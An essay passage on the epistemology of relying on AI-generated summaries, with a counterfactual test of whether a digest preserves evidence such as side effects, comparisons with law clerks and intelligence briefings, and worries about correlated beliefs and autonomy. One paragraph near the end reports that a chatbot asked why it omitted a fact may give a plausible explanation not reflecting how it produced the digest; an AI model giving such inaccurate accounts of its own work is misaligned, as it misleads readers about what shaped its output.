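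Part of this rule applies even if the reader never opens a source. When she sees four studies in a digest, her evidence includes their results and the fact that the digest showed them. A reader who commits selection neglect ignores that fact, so she breaks the rule by leaving out evidence she already has.

Whether the requirement also covers the source behind the link depends on what "available" means. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that evidence counts only if the person has it. Awkwardly, a reader could then keep an unwelcome fact from affecting what she is justified in believing by not clicking the link. Sanford Goldberg has developed the rival view that evidence a person should have had can also undermine her belief. But this view requires a standard for how much evidence she should have looked for. If she has a duty to click one link, it is hard to explain why she has no duty to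 click the next ten, and few people could do that for more than a handful of their beliefs.

The dispute matters less once a reader knows that digests often leave out the limits of a finding. She has that evidence whether or not she opens the source, and it should make her less confident. A reader who has never heard of the problem lacks this reason for doubt, so on the first view her overconfidence is justified, and the fault lies with whoever built or sold the product without telling her.

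Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, suggests that people are answering two questions. One is what is most probably true given everything, including what authorities report. The other is what a person would conclude from objective evidence and argument alone, even if that conclusion is somewhat less likely to be accurate. A reader could sensibly act on a reliable digest's conclusion while admitting that the matter is still open as far as she can see for herself.

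### A test: change what the digest left out

One way to test whether evidence influences a judgment is to ask whether different evidence would have changed it. For a digest, that means asking whether the reader would have decided otherwise if the facts it left out had been different. The test resembles Robert Nozick's condition for knowledge, that a person wouldn't believe the claim if it were false.

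Suppose that nobody in the migraine trial had fainted, and that two AI systems summarized the report in the same words: "Adults with migraine who took a new drug had two fewer migraine days a month than adults who took a placebo." The first system always mentions serious side effects when there are any, and the second never does. One woman reads the first system's digest, another reads the second's, and both ask their doctors for the drug. If people had fainted, the first woman would have read about it and could have decided differently, while the second would still have asked for the drug. So only the first woman's decision depends on the safety data, even though she never saw any. Scoring the digests alone could not reveal this difference, because the two texts are identical.

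In its simplest form, the test is too strict. If 20 good studies agree and a digest describes four, reversing one of the other 16 wouldn't change the reader's mind, and it shouldn't. The fair comparison is with people who read everything. Researchers could write two versions of the trial report, one in which nobody faints and one in which six people do, and have a system summarize each version many times. Suppose that 70% of people who read the full report want the drug if nobody fainted, and 20% if six did. Suppose also that the digests mention the fainting 60% of the time, and that readers react to it as strongly as they would in the full report:

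| | Nobody fainted | Six people fainted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full report | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Read a digest | 70% | 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40% | 30 points |

The digest has then preserved 30/50, or 60%, of the fainting's influence on people's decisions. The same experiment could measure this for any other fact, such as who paid for the trial.

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes something similar for the advice itself. It sorts recommendations into four groups: those with no support in the user's situation, those supported only in some more specific versions of it, those that hold throughout it, and those that hold even beyond it. "Ask your doctor about the new drug" would be in the second group for a person with migraine, because it holds only if she has aura. With a label like that, the woman would have known to find out what the advice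 depended on.

However, the changed-evidence test fails as a definition of weighing. A system could read the whole trial report and a patient's medical record, then show her a green or red light. If the system is good enough, her decision will change whenever an important fact changes, so she passes the test. But she hasn't seen any of the evidence and couldn't say which facts determined the colour. The test can show that evidence affected a decision, but not that the person who made the decision weighed it. The light may be all a patient needs to choose a drug, but a juror who relied on one to convict people wouldn't be doing her job, however accurate it was.

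### Clerks, intelligence officers and abstracts

Powerful people judged from digests long before language models existed. For decades, most US Supreme Court justices have pooled their law clerks, so that one clerk writes a memo on each petition for all of them. Intelligence officers condense secret reports for presidents. In 2005 a US commission concluded that the president's daily briefings before the Iraq war had overstated the case that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes, partly through eye-catching headlines and repetition. Scientists condense their own papers into abstracts, and some of the abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's sample already overgeneralized.

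Human digests can therefore have the same faults as AI ones and do great harm, but their readers have some means of defence. A justice knows who wrote the memo and may know the clerk's opinions. She can call him in, ask for the strongest argument on the other side, and see how well he answers. A president can ask how many separate informants support a claim. Matilda can telephone her colleague. Readers of an abstract seldom question its writer, but other scientists have read the paper and have reason to complain if the abstract overstates its findings.

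An AI digest can spread its slant to millions of people, who then appear to confirm one another, whereas a clerk's slant affects only one court. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds nothing to his word. Suppose five members of a committee each have a 70% chance of being right about a question. If they reach their views independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If all five take their view from the same digest, the committee will be right only 70% of the time, but it will always be unanimous and so look more reliable than a committee whose members disagree. The clerk pool has this problem on a small scale, since several justices start from the same memo. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* therefore warns against centralized uses of AI that weaken the contest between human intermediaries in public debate.

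An AI system also has no known interest, so readers can't tell which way to correct for bias, as they could with a scientist who works for the drug's manufacturer.

A reader can question a chatbot about its digest. If she asks "Did anyone faint?", it will answer, and may well be right if it has the report. But she has to think of the question first. If she asks why the digest didn't mention the fainting, the chatbot will give a plausible explanation that may not describe how it produced the digest. A clerk can invent an excuse too, but he can remember writing the memo, and he has a reputation to lose.

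### Readers who choose for themselves

Defenders of digests can reply that people without them don't weigh all the evidence either. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, more than half of the searches led to no outside website even when the AI Overview was hidden. Enke's participants neglected hidden numbers with no AI involved. A person who does her own research may open the page whose title she likes, read two paragraphs and stop. A digest of eight sources could be a clear improvement on that.

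This reply is a strong defence of relying on digests, but how well it holds depends on the reader. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study by Etkin and colleagues in which people who were already good at reading comprehension understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. Someone who would have read the trial report carefully has more to lose from a digest than someone who would have read only a headline.

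A reader who selects her own evidence, even carelessly, knows roughly how she chose it. If she read two pages and stopped, she could allow for that. Her neighbours will have read other pages and made different mistakes, so somebody may notice the errors. If they all read the same digest, their beliefs may be more accurate on average, but none of them can point out what it omits.

Some people may want to judge for themselves even if a digest would do it better. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) describes a tension between thinking some questions through, which seems to be part of a healthy intellectual life, and taking a question seriously, which means using the best route to the answer, usually somebody else's work. *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* argues that a person can be autonomous, running her own intellectual life, while relying on others for most of what she believes.

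Companies could design digests with this in mind. *Evaluating Epistemic Guardrails in AI Reading Assistants* (2026) suggests judging AI reading aids both by the quality of what they write and by whether they leave the reader responsible for interpreting the text. A digest of the migraine trial could give the results for people with and without aura and leave out the sentence that begins with "Overall".

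Hardwig thinks independence in everything would make people less rational, and says he chooses where to be independent. The woman with migraine could do the same. She could rely on a digest to choose a headache diary, but read the trial report herself before she takes the drug. To decide well when to read for herself, she would need to know where digests tend to leave out something important, and she can't learn that from the digests.
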